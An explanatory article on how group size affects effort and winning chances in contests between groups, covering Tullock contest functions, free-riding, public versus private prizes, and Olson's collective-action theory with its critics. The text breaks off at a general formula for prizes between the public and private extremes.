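# Group size in contests between groups: when larger groups outspend smaller ones despite free-riding

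## What a contest between groups is

A contest between groups, or group contest, is a competition in which the members of rival groups put in money or effort that they cannot get back, and one group wins the prize. Examples from Sheremeta's *Behavior in Group Contests* (2015) are wars between countries, competition between political parties, team sports and rent-seeking (spending money or time to win favours from government). One of the oldest questions about such contests is whether the larger or the smaller group puts in more, and which is likelier to win.

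The United States sugar program shows why the answer is not obvious. The program keeps the price of sugar up by limiting how much, domestic or foreign, reaches the American market. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated in *Sugar Program* (2023) that producers gain $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion a year from it. There are about 14,000 sugar farms, so the average farm gains between $100,000 and $190,000. Consumers lose more, $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion, but the loss is spread over some 335 million people. In On Point's *The big influence of big sugar*, a radio broadcast of June 2026, Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calculated the loss at less than ten dollars a person, which is too little to move most people to write an angry letter to Congress. The growers' side does contact Congress. Grabow retold a story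 from the politician John Boehner, who said that he once told a sugar lobbyist the program ought to go, and that his office phone then rang for five weeks.

The growers will not necessarily outspend the consumers. If every American gave one dollar to a campaign against the program, the campaign would have $335 million, and the average sugar farm would have to give about $24,000 to match it. A large group can raise a lot of money even if each member has little motive to give. Whether it does depends on how much less each of its members gives than each member of the smaller group.

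The real contest is also more complicated than growers against shoppers. GAO counts food manufacturers as consumers, and they buy sugar in bulk and have a strong reason to lobby. Bloomberg Law's *Big Sugar and Candy Make Nice in Washington Lobbying War Detente* (2025) describes more than 40 lobbyists from the two industries facing each other across a hotel conference table. The two sides differ in wealth, organisation and stakes as well as in size, so the sugar program alone is not enough to isolate the effect of size.

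### The model, piece by piece

Economists isolate the effect of group size by simplifying the contest to two groups, A and B, whose members are all alike. In the running example, group A has nine members, group B has four, and they compete for a prize of Y = 100.

Each member chooses an effort, e, which can be zero. Effort might mean dollars, hours or physical risk. Everybody chooses at the same time and independently, and nobody can compel anybody else. Members can't recover their effort, whether or not their group wins.

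In the basic model, a group's strength is the sum of its members' efforts, written X_A for group A and X_B for group B. If each of A's nine members gives 2, then X_A = 18. Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg added up efforts this way in *Rent-seeking for pure public goods* (1990, reprinted 2001), which models two localities competing for a pollution clean-up.

Next comes the contest success function, the rule that turns the strengths of the groups into their chances of winning. In the basic form, a group's chance is its share of total strength:

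p_A = X_A / (X_A + X_B)

The contest works like a lottery in which each unit of effort is one ticket, and the group holding the drawn ticket takes the prize. With strengths of 30 and 10, A wins three times in four. If nobody makes any effort, each group has an equal chance. The weaker group always has some chance of winning, so this model fits lobbying and war better than it fits an auction.

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced this function in 1980 to describe rent-seeking, in a slightly more general form that raises each strength to a power r:

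p_A = X_A^r / (X_A^r + X_B^r)

The power r measures decisiveness, or how strongly the chance of winning responds to the ratio of strengths. When r = 1, the formula reduces to the lottery. When r = 2, the same strengths of 30 and 10 give A a chance of 900/1000, or 90 per cent. As r grows without limit, the stronger group's chance of winning approaches 100 per cent. Theorists use this formula partly for convenience, but it also has deeper justifications. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the justifications for contest success functions into four types and conclude that this form has a derivation of every type. For instance, it can be derived from axioms about how chances should behave, or from random noise in the contestants' performance.

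The usual assumption is that an effort of e costs e^γ/γ, where the cost exponent γ (gamma) sets how fast the cost rises with effort. With γ = 1, every unit of effort costs 1, however many the member has already given. With γ = 2, the cost is e²/2, so raising effort from 2 to 4 raises its cost from 2 to 8. A member's expected payoff is the group's chance of winning times the prize's value to that member, minus the cost of the member's own effort.

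The standard way to predict which efforts people choose is Nash equilibrium, a set of efforts such that no member could do better by changing their own effort while everybody else's stayed the same. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) makes explicit that "everybody else" includes the member's own colleagues. Each of the nine members of A treats what the other eight and the four rivals give as fixed, rather than agreeing on a budget with the group.

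The assumption that group members are identical is strong, but it can be relaxed. In *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, Baik and Lee (2025) consider regions competing to host an airport. Some residents want the airport for the jobs, while others oppose it because of the noise and can work against their own region's bid. For a question about group size, though, it helps if groups differ only in size.

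### Free-riding

Suppose that the prize is worth 100 to each member of the winning group, that a unit of effort costs 1, and, for illustration, that both groups currently have a strength of 40. If a member of A gave one more unit, A's chance of winning would rise from 40/80 to 41/81, or from 50 to about 50.6 per cent. That rise is worth about 0.62 to the member, less than the unit costs, so the member does not give it. But it would also be worth 0.62 to each of the other eight members, at no cost to them, so the unit would be worth 5.56 to the nine together and cost only 1.

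This gap causes free-riding, which means contributing less than would be best for one's group because each member bears the full cost of their own effort but shares the benefit with the others. Members in this model still contribute, but they stop too early from the group's point of view. If both strengths had been 20 instead of 40, an extra unit would have returned 1.22 to the contributor alone, so a purely selfish member would have given it.

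In general, a small extra effort by a member of A raises the group's chance at the rate

X_B / (X_A + X_B)²

per unit. Multiply by the value of the prize to one member and the result is the return to the contributor. Multiply again by the number of members and it is the return to the group. So a contributor receives one-ninth of what the effort earns for A, while a contributor in B receives a quarter of what it earns for B. The larger group has the wider gap.

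A member has a second reason to hold back. The more the colleagues give, the less a further unit of effort achieves, because X_A, which includes their efforts, appears only in the denominator of the formula. Against a rival strength of 20, a small extra effort returns 1.25 per unit when A's own strength is 20, but only 0.80 when the other members have raised it to 30. If effort costs 1 per unit, a member has reason to contribute in the first case but not in the second.

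"Best for one's group" means best given the rival group's effort, not best for everyone. If both groups stopped free-riding and doubled their efforts, their chances of winning would not change and all 13 people would be poorer.

Members are also less tempted to free-ride when they have enough at stake individually. In 2026 Californians voted on a tax on billionaires. Rogelberg, in *Google co-founder Sergey Brin has now spent $100 million*, reported that Brin stood to owe $13 billion if it passed. His $100 million would pay for itself, for him alone, if it cut the chance of the tax passing by about 0.8 of a percentage point. The opponents outspent the supporters by more than ten to one and won, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Each of the few people facing the tax had an enormous stake, so it would be rash to credit the result to their small number.

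### Public and private prizes

Even among identical people, group size can change what each member has at stake. It depends on the prize.

A public prize is worth the same to each member of the winning group whatever the group's size. Esteban and Ray's example is a 10 per cent tariff, which protects each domestic producer equally whether there are five producers or five hundred. Such a prize is public only within the group, and outsiders may get nothing from it or even suffer from it. A private prize has to be divided among the members. An extra $1 billion for Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people, is private because more claimants means less for each. *Group Size, Collective Action and Complementarities in Efforts* (Cheikbossian and Fayat, 2018) gives the example of two departments of a company competing for a bonus that the winning department will split equally.

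Many prizes combine benefits that every member of a group can enjoy in full with benefits that members must divide. A higher sugar price gives a grower the same gain per pound however many other growers there are. The marketing allotments, another part of the sugar program, limit how much domestic processors may sell. The Department of Agriculture sets a total and splits it, roughly 46 per cent to cane and 54 per cent to beet, so a bigger share for one processor leaves less for the rest.

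Cheikbossian and Fayat cover the whole range with one number, the rivalry of the prize, δ (delta). Each member of a winning group of n receives Y/n^δ. In the running example:

| Rivalry of the prize | Worth to each of the 9 in A | Worth to each of the 4 in B |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 (public) | 100 | 100 |
| δ = 0.5 | 33.3 | 50 |
| δ = 1 (private) | 11.1 | 25 |

With a private prize, members of the larger group have two reasons to contribute less. Each captures a smaller fraction of what their effort earns for the group, and the group as a whole has no more to win than its rival. A public prize removes the second reason. Victory is worth 900 to A's members combined and only 400 to B's, so the larger group has more to gain from winning, even though no single member of A gains more than a member of B.

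### Four meanings of success

Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups further their interests less well than smaller ones. His argument set off a long dispute, partly between people who were answering different questions. Four questions are easy to confuse: whether a larger group puts in less effort per member, whether it puts in more effort in total, whether it is more likely to win, and whether each of its members ends up with a higher payoff.

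Suppose each member of A gives 3 and each member of B gives 5, at a cost of 1 per unit. These numbers are arbitrary and are not a solution of the model, but they show that the four answers can differ.

| | Group A (9 members) | Group B (4 members) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per member | 3 | 5 |
| Total effort | 27 | 20 |
| Chance of winning | 57.4% | 42.6% |
| Payoff per member, public prize | 54.4 | 37.6 |
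| Payoff per member, private prize | 3.4 | 5.6 |

Members of the larger group each give 40 per cent less, but their group still gives more in total and is the favourite. So even solid evidence that people give less in larger groups does not establish that larger groups lose. Nine people out-contribute four as long as each gives more than four-ninths of what a member of the smaller group gives, which here means more than about 2.2. At 2 each, A's total would drop to 18 and B would be ahead.

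The efforts and chances of winning are the same in the last two rows, but the groups' ranking by payoff per member is reversed. If the prize is private, A wins more often but its members are worse off than B's because they split the 100 nine ways. Esteban and Ray therefore treat the chance of winning and the payoff per member as separate notions of a group's effectiveness. Somebody choosing which group to join would care about the payoff.

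In the basic model, a group's chance of winning is its share of the two groups' total effort, so the group that puts in more effort is always more likely to win. This result depends on adding up the efforts of each group's members. Sheremeta also describes "best-shot" contests, in which a group's strength depends only on its best performer. Under that rule, A's strength would be 3 and B's would be 5, so A would win only three times in eight despite putting in more effort overall.

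"Larger groups win more often" is also ambiguous, a point Esteban and Ray credit to an anonymous referee. It can compare two groups within one contest, as the table does with nine members against four. It can also mean that a given group's chances improve when it gains members, say when A grows from nine to ten. B's members may then change their efforts in response, so one must compare the equilibria before and after A grows.

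## Olson's argument that larger groups do worse, and the early objections

Decades before Olson, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto used group size to explain why protectionists so often get their way. In a passage that Esteban and Ray quote from a 1927 text, Pareto imagines a measure that costs a thousand people one franc each and gives one person a thousand francs. Although the total loss equals the gain, Pareto expects the one person to succeed, because that person will work hard to get the measure passed while the thousand resist weakly. Tariffs, like the sugar program, also take a little from each of many people and give a lot to a few, but on a larger scale.

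The thousand people in this example have two handicaps. Each has only a franc to lose, so even someone who could block the measure alone wouldn't go to much trouble to do it. They also depend on one another, because anyone who resists mostly benefits the other 999. Olson built a general theory on this dependence.

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued against the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act on it just as an individual acts on a private one. The growers of a crop may all want a tariff, but each will get the higher price whether or not they helped pay for the campaign. Olson called such a benefit a collective good, which a group can't feasibly withhold from any member once one member has it. Law and order is also a collective good, and Olson observed that no major state in modern history has been able to live on voluntary contributions instead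 of taxes, despite patriotism and the usefulness of what states provide.

### When one member would pay for everything

Olson's analysis starts with a single member who is deciding whether to buy the good alone. Let V be what the good is worth to the whole group, C its total cost, and F the fraction of the group's gain that goes to this member. The member receives F × V and pays C, so buying the good alone is worthwhile if

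F > C / V

Suppose a lobbying campaign costs 20 and would bring a group 100, shared equally, so C/V is one-fifth. In a group of four, each member would get 25, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. In a group of nine, each member would get about 11, so nobody would spend 20 to get it.

When the group can have more or less of the good, a member's share of the benefit also determines how much that member buys. The smaller the share, the sooner the member stops buying, and the further this free-riding leaves the group short of the amount that would be best for it.

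When members have unequal stakes in a shared good, the one with the most at stake buys the most of it, and the others may already have as much as they would have paid for. Olson called this a tendency for the great to be exploited by the small, and suggested that it could explain why large countries bear a disproportionate share of NATO's costs.

Olson sorted groups by what a single member can accomplish. A privileged group has at least one member who would gain from providing some of the good even if they bore the whole expense, as any of the four in the example would. In an intermediate group, nobody would gain that much, but members can notice whether another member is contributing, so they can bargain or threaten to stop contributing themselves. Olson thought such a group might or might not get the good. A latent group is so large that no one notices whether any particular member contributes,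 and Olson concluded that it will not voluntarily provide itself with the good. A group's size strongly affects which type it is but doesn't determine it. For example, if all the homeowners in a town want lower property taxes, one who owns vast estates may have enough to gain to pay for the whole campaign.

Outside privileged groups, members have to organise before they get anything. Somebody must find them, bargain with them over who pays what, and staff an office. Olson argued that these costs rise with the number of members, although the cost per member may fall, and that a group must cover a minimum of them before it obtains the first unit of the good. A large group therefore faces a higher initial cost, in addition to each member's weaker motive to contribute.

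Olson attributed the existence of large organisations to selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether the individual contributed. His dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008), which restates the theory, gives several examples. American farm organisations deduct their dues from the rebates that associated cooperatives and insurance companies pay to farmers. Associations of doctors and lawyers offer members publications, referrals and insurance. Unions have often made membership a condition of employment, which an organisation of the unemployed could hardly do. A group that pays contributors a larger share of the prize is also using a selective incentive.

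### Three claims about size

Olson's summary of the effect of group size combines three distinct claims. He says that a larger group falls further short of the amount of the good that would be best for it, that it is less likely to obtain any of the good at all, and that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests."

Olson introduced this last claim with "in short", as if it summarized the other two. But it is stronger than they are, at least if furthering an interest less means obtaining less. Suppose a group would ideally have 10 units of some good and gets 8. The group then grows, and it would now ideally have 30 units but gets 12. Its shortfall has risen from 2 units to 18, but it has 50% more of the good than before.

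Olson's supporting observations don't separate these claims either. For example, the sociologist John James found that in a large bank, the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. This is good evidence about how to design a committee, but a poor guide to how thousands of growers or taxpayers will fare, because the bank appointed its committees and chose their sizes to suit their tasks.

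### Total supply can rise while each member gives less

Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, kept Olson's framework and asked whether the total amount of the collective good falls as a group grows. The answer depends on how a member reacts when the others give more.

If the other members provide one more unit of the good, a member who is free to cut back can contribute one unit less, have the same amount of the good as before, and save money. People who are better off usually want a little more of most things, including the collective good, so the member cuts back by less than a full unit. Economists call this an income effect. Chamberlin noted that Olson had ignored it and considered only the case in which a member cuts back by exactly one unit for every unit the others add.

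A small example shows how much turns on this. Suppose that a member who was alone would provide 12 units, and that for every unit the others provide, each member cuts back by an amount s. If all n members give the same amount, g, then

g = 12 − s(n − 1)g, so g = 12 / (1 + s(n − 1))

| Type of collective good | Cutback per unit from others (s) | Group of 4: each gives | Group of 4: total | Group of 9: each gives | Group of 9: total |
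|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferior | 1.5 | 2.2 | 8.7 | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| No income effect | 1 | 3 | 12 | 1.3 | 12 |
| Normal | 0.5 | 4.8 | 19.2 | 2.4 | 21.6 |
| Superior | 0 | 12 | 48 | 12 | 108 |

If the good is inferior, meaning that people want less of it as they become richer, members cut back by more than the others add, and the total falls as the group grows. If income does not affect demand for the good, the total stays at 12 whatever the group's size. If the good is normal, meaning that people want more of it as they become richer but still put some of any extra money into other things, the total rises as the group grows, even though each member gives less. If the good is superior, members do not cut back at all, and the total grows at least in proportion to the group. Chamberlin considered this last case so unlikely that he left it out of the rest of the analysis.

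The normal case is the most plausible one for ordinary people's contributions, and it contradicts Olson's claim about the total. McGuire (1974), in *Group Size, Group Homogeneity, and the Aggregate Provision*, reached the same conclusion in the same year. Okuguchi (1984), in *Utility function, group size, and the aggregate provision*, extended the result to members with different tastes, under an assumption about those tastes that Okuguchi considered reasonable.

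Chamberlin also found an effect that supports Olson's argument. If a larger membership crowds the good, so that each member gets less out of a given amount of it, growth in the group can reduce the total. Which effect is larger depends on Olson's distinction between exclusive and inclusive goods. An exclusive good is like a private prize, since newcomers take their share from existing members. For example, when firms hold up the price of their product by restricting output, a new firm that sells at the high price takes sales from them. An inclusive good is closer to a public prize. A tax cut, for instance, expands when more firms qualify for it. Chamberlin concluded that the total rises with group size for inclusive goods and falls for exclusive ones.

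This is awkward for Olson, who put firms in the inclusive category whenever they lobby for a tariff or lower taxes, and lobbying was one of the book's main subjects. A partial defence is that a company that judges a tariff by its effect on profit has no reason to want a higher one merely because it has become richer, so the row with no income effect may describe it better than the normal row. But in that row the total is the same for four members as for nine, and Olson's claim holds only if the total falls as the group grows.

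### What the good costs

Large groups also seemed to act more often, which gave sociologists another reason to doubt Olson. *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) cites a study of the American riots of the 1960s in which the size of a city's black population was the best predictor of disorder, and another in which the size of the student body predicted campus demonstrations. Neither finding refutes Olson, because a larger population has more chances to produce a riot or demonstration, and a riot is not the same as obtaining a collective good. But they suggested that size brings an advantage that Olson's theory left out.

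Oliver and Marwell traced the disagreement to how the cost of the good changes with group size. In the earlier example, a lobbying campaign cost 20 and was worth 25 to each of four members. Suppose five more people join, while the cost and the value to each member stay the same. Each member's fraction of the group's gain (F) falls from a quarter to a ninth, but the group's gain (V) rises from 100 to 225, so C/V falls from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent, and each member would still pay for the campaign alone. The number of members cancels out of Olson's condition because F × V is what the good is worth to one member. If the cost rose in proportion to the group, from 20 to 45, no member would pay for the campaign alone.

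When a good costs the same however many people use it, adding people to the group doesn't weaken anyone's motive to provide it. Olson is right when the cost rises in proportion to the number of users. Oliver and Marwell illustrate both cases with university computers. A shared $500 terminal gives its buyer a tenth of full access in a department of ten and a hundredth in a department of a hundred, so the buyer would have to value full access at more than $5,000 in the small department and $50,000 in the large one. But when Oliver and Marwell bought software licensed for the whole computer, they didn't care how many colleagues would also use it, and they put it in a public file.

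The relevant cost is what the group's members must spend to get what they want. A tax loophole for a thousand companies costs the treasury far more than a loophole for one, but the companies don't pay for it, and lobbying for either loophole may cost about the same. Many political goals are like this, which is why Oliver and Marwell thought few collective goods fit Olson's argument.

Oliver and Marwell added that a large group is more likely to contain somebody with unusual interest and means. In their example, a computer centre can join an international network if one user pays the whole fee, and one user in a hundred is willing and able to. A centre with 10 users then has about a 10 per cent chance of joining, one with 100 users has about a 63 per cent chance, and one with 1,000 is practically certain to join. A larger group may even need fewer contributors. Suppose that users are raising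 $125 for a program and would give $5 on average, with some variation. They calculate that if the most generous users pay, it takes 20 of them in a group of 100, 17 in a group of 1,000 and 16 in a group of 10,000.

These calculations assume that each person is prepared to give a fairly fixed amount, which leaves out much of the free-riding. If ten users of a computer centre would each be willing to pay the fee, each has a reason to wait for one of the other nine to pay it.

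A larger group can be less likely to act even when the cost of acting does not grow with its size, because each member can wait for someone else to do it. Suppose that one phone call will get a fault repaired, that calling costs each person half of what the repair is worth to them, and that everybody calls with the same probability. In equilibrium each person must be indifferent between calling and waiting, which requires a 50 per cent chance that none of the others calls, whatever the group's size. The chance that somebody calls is then 75 per cent in a group of two, 60 per cent in a group of four and 54 per cent in a group of nine. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, proved that the best achievable chance of success also falls with group size when the good needs some fixed number of contributors greater than one, which confirmed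 a conjecture of Olson's for this class of games. Their players all have the same, known costs, whereas Oliver and Marwell's example depends on a few people who care much more than the rest and know that they may have to act alone.

### What survives of Olson's argument

Olson anticipated part of the objection. In a footnote in the book, he described a good so cheap that any one member of a group would pay for it, then supposed that millions of people joined the group while the cost stayed the same. He conceded that one person would still provide the good, so a very large group could get a small amount of it. He dismissed the case as empirically trivial and added that the amount would be absurdly small compared with what millions of people ought to have. He also declined to save the theory by defining every group that succeeds as small, since that would have made it impossible to refute.

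The numbers above support the remaining claim, that larger groups fall further short of what would be best for them. The normal row of the table fits members who each have an income of 24 and whose satisfaction is their private spending multiplied by the total amount of the good. Such a group does best when everybody gives 12. Four members would then provide 48 units, but acting separately they provide 19.2, or 40 per cent of the best amount. Nine members would provide 108 but actually provide 21.6, or 20 per cent. Members of the larger group are still better off, since each has 21.6 to spend privately and 21.6 units of the good, compared with 19.2 of each in the smaller group.

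Even this claim assumes that contributions simply add up, and Liu and Sandler (2024) found in *Public goods, group size, and provision aggregation* that the effect of size depends on how contributions combine. It also assumes that people calculate as the theory supposes. In laboratory experiments reported in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac et al., 1994), groups of 40 and 100 provided a public good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10. In experiments with up to 100 people, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2018) found that large groups did as well as small ones, even when a single contribution had almost no effect. The shortfall follows logically if self-interested people decide separately, but real people may fall short by less.

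Organising costs better support Olson's argument on the question of whether large groups act at all. *The Group Size Paradox Revisited* (Pecorino and Temimi, 2008) takes a model in which larger groups always provide more and adds a small fixed cost of taking part, such as the time it takes to learn about an issue or get to a meeting. Large groups then provide nothing if the members have to divide enough of the benefit among themselves. Each member would make only a tiny contribution and get a tiny return, so even a small entry cost is enough to deter everyone.

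Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, work out how much an organisation can do about this. In their model, a group succeeds if a required number of its members take part. Success is worth the same to everyone, and each member knows only their own cost of taking part. Without an organisation, the outcome in very large groups depends on how fast the required number grows with membership. The critical rate is membership raised to the power of two-thirds, at which a group eight times as large needs four times as many participants. If the required number grows more slowly than that, success becomes practically certain. If it grows faster, the chance of success drops to zero once the group passes a certain size.

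An organisation that can neither force its members nor pay them can still ask for volunteers. Suppose a community event needs three people out of ten and is worth 0.5 to each of the ten, and each person's cost of helping is somewhere between 0 and 1. Drawing three names by lot would not work, because a person with a cost of 0.8 would refuse to turn up. In Battaglini and Palfrey's model, the organisation asks who is willing to help. If fewer than three people are, it cancels the event before anyone has spent time on it. Otherwise it picks three of the willing at random, and each of them knows that the event will fail without them.

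This procedure comes close to the best that any organisation without coercion or payments can do. When the required number of participants grows quickly with group size, the chance of success still shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the procedure can be effective for groups of thousands. For tens of millions of people it is no better than having no organisation, and only an authority that can compel its members will work. Olson was therefore right about the value of organisation and the need for compulsion in the very largest groups, but too pessimistic about large groups whose required number of participants grows slowly.

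### One group and no rival

The models in this dispute have a single group that tries to provide itself with something at a cost no opponent can change. According to Esteban and Ray, Chamberlin remarked in 1974 that most theory of collective goods dealt with a single group, and that the next step was to study several in competition. Yet Olson's theory is best known for a conclusion about competition. Pecorino's encyclopedia chapter *Group size paradox* (2025) describes it as the view that concentrated interests are likely to prevail over diffuse ones in politics because they are better at providing themselves with political action.

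A one-group model can't establish that, because a group can provide far less than would be best for it and still beat its rival. In the example above, the nine people provided a fifth of what would have been best for their group and the four provided two-fifths of what would have been best for theirs, but the nine still provided more.

A rival also changes what a group gains from its effort. In a one-group model, 20 units of effort produce a given amount of the good, whereas in a contest the result also depends on the rival's total effort. That total depends on how many members the rival has, how much they free-ride, and how they respond to the first group's effort. Growth in one group can therefore change the incentives of people in the other.

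Esteban and Ray call the view that emerged from criticism of Olson the "common wisdom". It holds that larger groups do worse when members have to divide the good, but may do better when they can all enjoy it in full. In Esteban and Ray's own model, which adds a rival group and an increasing cost of effort, the larger group can be more likely to win even when the prize is entirely private.

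## Constant costs: why size brings a tie or a disadvantage

A group contest is simplest to solve when members' efforts add up and every unit of effort costs the same (γ = 1). Constant cost fits donations that are small relative to the donors' wealth, since the tenth dollar costs a donor as much as the first. It fits volunteers' time less well, because an extra hour is harder to spare for someone who has already given ten.

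### A public prize: equal totals from unequal groups

Suppose victory is worth 100 to each member of the winning group. Cheikbossian and Fayat give the example of a green lobby and a producer lobby fighting over whether to tighten an environmental regulation.

A small extra effort returns 100 × X_B / (X_A + X_B)² per unit to the member of A who makes it, and it costs 1. While the return is above 1 the member should give more, and when it is below 1 the member should give less. So if the members of A contribute anything in equilibrium, the two must be equal:

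100 × X_B / (X_A + X_B)² = 1

The same reasoning for a member of B gives

100 × X_A / (X_A + X_B)² = 1

These first-order conditions differ only in the numerator, so both can hold only if X_A = X_B. If X is this common total, each condition becomes 100X / (2X)² = 1, which simplifies to 25/X = 1, so X = 25.

Each group contributes 25 and wins half the time, whether it has four members, nine or a million, because the number of members does not enter the calculation. Cheikbossian and Fayat credit Katz and colleagues with showing this first, in 1990. If members contribute equally, each of the nine in A gives 2.78 and each of the four in B gives 6.25.

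Nobody gains by changing their effort. If a member of A added one unit, the group's chance would rise from 50 to 50.98 per cent, which is worth 0.98 to that member but costs 1. If the member cut one unit, the chance would fall to 49.0 per cent, which would lose the member 1.02 and save only 1.

Extra members don't help A because they don't change how much any member wants A to spend in total. As long as B gives 25, everyone in A would stop contributing once A's total reached 25. If a tenth person joined and gave 2, the other nine would give 2 less in total. This is the "no income effect" row in the table of Chamberlin's cases, because a unit of effort always costs a member 1, however much that member has already given up.

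The larger group still free-rides more. When each group gives 25, A's nine members provide a fifth of the 125 that would be best for them together, given what B spends. B's four members provide a third of their best total, which is 75. Olson's claim about the shortfall is therefore correct in this contest, but the larger group does not lose, because it has more to gain. If each group could agree on a budget and enforce it, A would act like one contestant with 900 at stake and B like one with 400, and A would win nine times in 13. Free-riding removes this advantage and leaves the two groups equally likely to win.

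### Who pays the 25

The first-order condition for a member of A contains the two groups' totals but not the member's own contribution, so it is the same for all nine members and holds however they divide the 25 among themselves. Even if one person paid all of it, that person would not gain by cutting back, and the other eight would not gain by adding anything, since A already spends as much as they would want to pay for.

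*Technological Determinants of the Group-Size Paradox* (Kolmar and Rommeswinkel, 2011) accordingly describes the equilibrium as unique only up to redistribution within a group, and Sheremeta notes that all but one member may free-ride. The figures of 2.78 and 6.25 are therefore averages, not predictions about any individual. The theory fits a campaign funded by one rich backer as well as one funded equally by nine subscribers, so it can be tested only against group totals.

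This freedom disappears when members value the prize differently. Suppose that three members of A value victory at 100, 81 and 64. Against a rival strength of 25, a member who values victory at v wants A's total to be

√(25v) − 25

For these three, that is 25, 20 and 15. Suppose the second member starts by giving 20. The keenest member then adds 5 to bring the total to 25. That is more than the second member wants to pay for, so the second member cuts back and the keenest member makes up the difference. This continues until the keenest member pays the whole 25 and the other two pay nothing.

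Baik showed in *Effort Levels in Contests* (1993, reprinted 2001), and again in a 2008 paper, that only the members who value the prize most contribute. Lee and Song's *Optimal Group Contest* describes this as an extreme free-riding problem. It takes Olson's "exploitation of the great by the small" to its limit, since the small contribute nothing. The result depends on constant cost. If effort became more costly as the member who values the prize most gave more, the others could add a little at a lower cost. A tight budget can also lead others to contribute. If the member who values the prize most had only 10 to spend, the second would add 10 to reach a total of 20.

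A group's chance of winning therefore depends on the member who values victory most. If that member valued victory at 150 in A and 100 in B, A would contribute 36, B would contribute 24, and A would win 60 per cent of the time. The odds, 3 to 2, equal the ratio of these two valuations. The other members' stakes make no difference, however large their total. Recruiting helps a group only if the recruit cares more about winning than anybody already in it. A larger group may still have an indirect advantage because, as Oliver and Marwell argued, it is more likely to contain somebody with an unusually strong interest.

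The sugar program illustrates how much the highest stake can matter. If no grower had more than $150,000 at stake and no consumer more than ten dollars, then with constant costs the consumers would have about one chance in 15,000 of winning, whether there were 335 of them or 335 million. The growers' advantage would come entirely from what one person has at stake. In reality, food manufacturers, who have far more than ten dollars at stake, do much of the lobbying on the consumers' side, as the theory suggests. But its strict prediction, that one company on each side pays for everything, is hard to reconcile with a room of more than 40 lobbyists.

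### Members who want their own group to lose

Some members of a group may be worse off if their group wins. Baik and Lee model this with a contest for an airport, in which residents can sabotage their own region's bid. A region's strength is the effort of residents who support the bid minus the sabotage of those who oppose it, and a parameter θ sets how many units of support one unit of sabotage cancels. Strength can be negative, and if it is negative in both regions, the region with the lower strength is less likely to get the airport.

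In each of two similar regions, the keenest supporter would gain 100 from the airport, and one unit of sabotage cancels one unit of support (θ = 1). Without sabotage, each of these two supporters spends 25, as in the ordinary contest.

An opponent in one of these regions will either do nothing or cancel the whole bid, because sabotage is more effective the weaker the bid already is. Against a rival strength of 25, cutting the region's strength from 25 to 24 lowers its chance of getting the airport by about one percentage point, while cutting it from 1 to 0 lowers the chance by almost four. Cancelling the whole bid costs 25 and removes a 50 per cent risk of living with the airport, so it is worthwhile for anyone who would lose more than 50 if the airport came.

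If the worst-hit resident in each region would lose 50 or less, there is no sabotage, and the two keenest supporters compete as before. If that resident would lose 200 or more, the supporters spend nothing, and the worst-hit resident in each region spends a quarter of the potential loss on keeping the airport away, so a loss of 200 leads each to spend 50. As in the ordinary contest, everyone else free-rides, including the other opponents.

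Baik and Lee show that for losses between 50 and 200, there is no equilibrium in which each player chooses a definite effort. If an opponent cancels the bid, its supporter is wasting money and would rather stop. Once the supporter stops, the opponent has nothing left to cancel and would rather stop too, which gives the supporter a reason to start again.

The number of people on each side matters no more with sabotage than without it. Suppose each region has eight residents who would each gain up to 100 and one who would lose 200. In each region, the eight supporters do nothing and only the opponent exerts effort.

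Part of this depends on how one models sabotage. Baik (2023), in *Contests between Two Groups for a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, had earlier assumed that opponents work for the rival group's bid instead of subtracting from their own group's. For example, someone who opposes a housing development in their own town helps the other town to get it. In that model two people are active and everyone else in both towns free-rides. The two may live in the same town, where one is the person who most wants the development there and the other is the person who most wants it elsewhere. The model has an equilibrium in each case Baik considers, so conflicting interests within a group do not by themselves produce the endless cycle of starting and stopping.

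### A private prize: the smaller group wins more often

Now suppose that the winners must divide the 100 equally. Victory is worth 100/9, or 11.1, to each member of A and 25 to each member of B. The first-order conditions become

(100/9) × X_B / (X_A + X_B)² = 1

(100/4) × X_A / (X_A + X_B)² = 1

Both left-hand sides equal 1, so X_B/9 must equal X_A/4, and

X_A / X_B = 4/9

A's odds of winning are the inverse of the size ratio. Although A has more than twice as many members, it wins only four times in 13, or about 31 per cent of the time. Since A's share of total effort is 4/13, the second condition gives a combined effort of 25 × 4/13, or 7.69, of which A contributes 2.37 and B 5.33. If the members of each group contribute equally, each gives 0.26 in A and 1.33 in B, a ratio of about one to five.

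Free-riding multiplies the larger group's odds of winning by four-ninths here, as it did with the public prize. There, it reduced A's odds from 9 to 4 in its favour to even. With a private prize, both groups would have 100 at stake if each could agree on a budget, and they would tie. When members decide alone, A's odds fall to 4 to 9, because A has no larger stake to offset the free-riding.

Pareto's thousand people, who each have one franc at stake against one person with a thousand francs at stake, are in the same position. With constant costs, they would win one time in 1,001, the same chance a single person with one franc at stake would have against that opponent.

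This is the case in which Olson's conclusion holds in full. Each member of the larger group gives less, the group gives less in total and wins less often, and its members end up worse off, with an expected payoff of about 3.2 each against 16.0 in the smaller group. The conclusion also holds when a group grows. A tenth member would reduce A's total effort from 2.37 to 2.04 and its chance of winning from 30.8 to 28.6 per cent. But Olson also meant the argument to apply to tariffs and tax cuts. To the extent that such prizes are public within the group, constant costs produce a tie.

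### How little it takes to break the tie

Many prizes lie between these extremes. If each member of a winning group of n receives Y/n^δ, the same steps give

X_A / X_B = (n_A / n_B)^(−δ)

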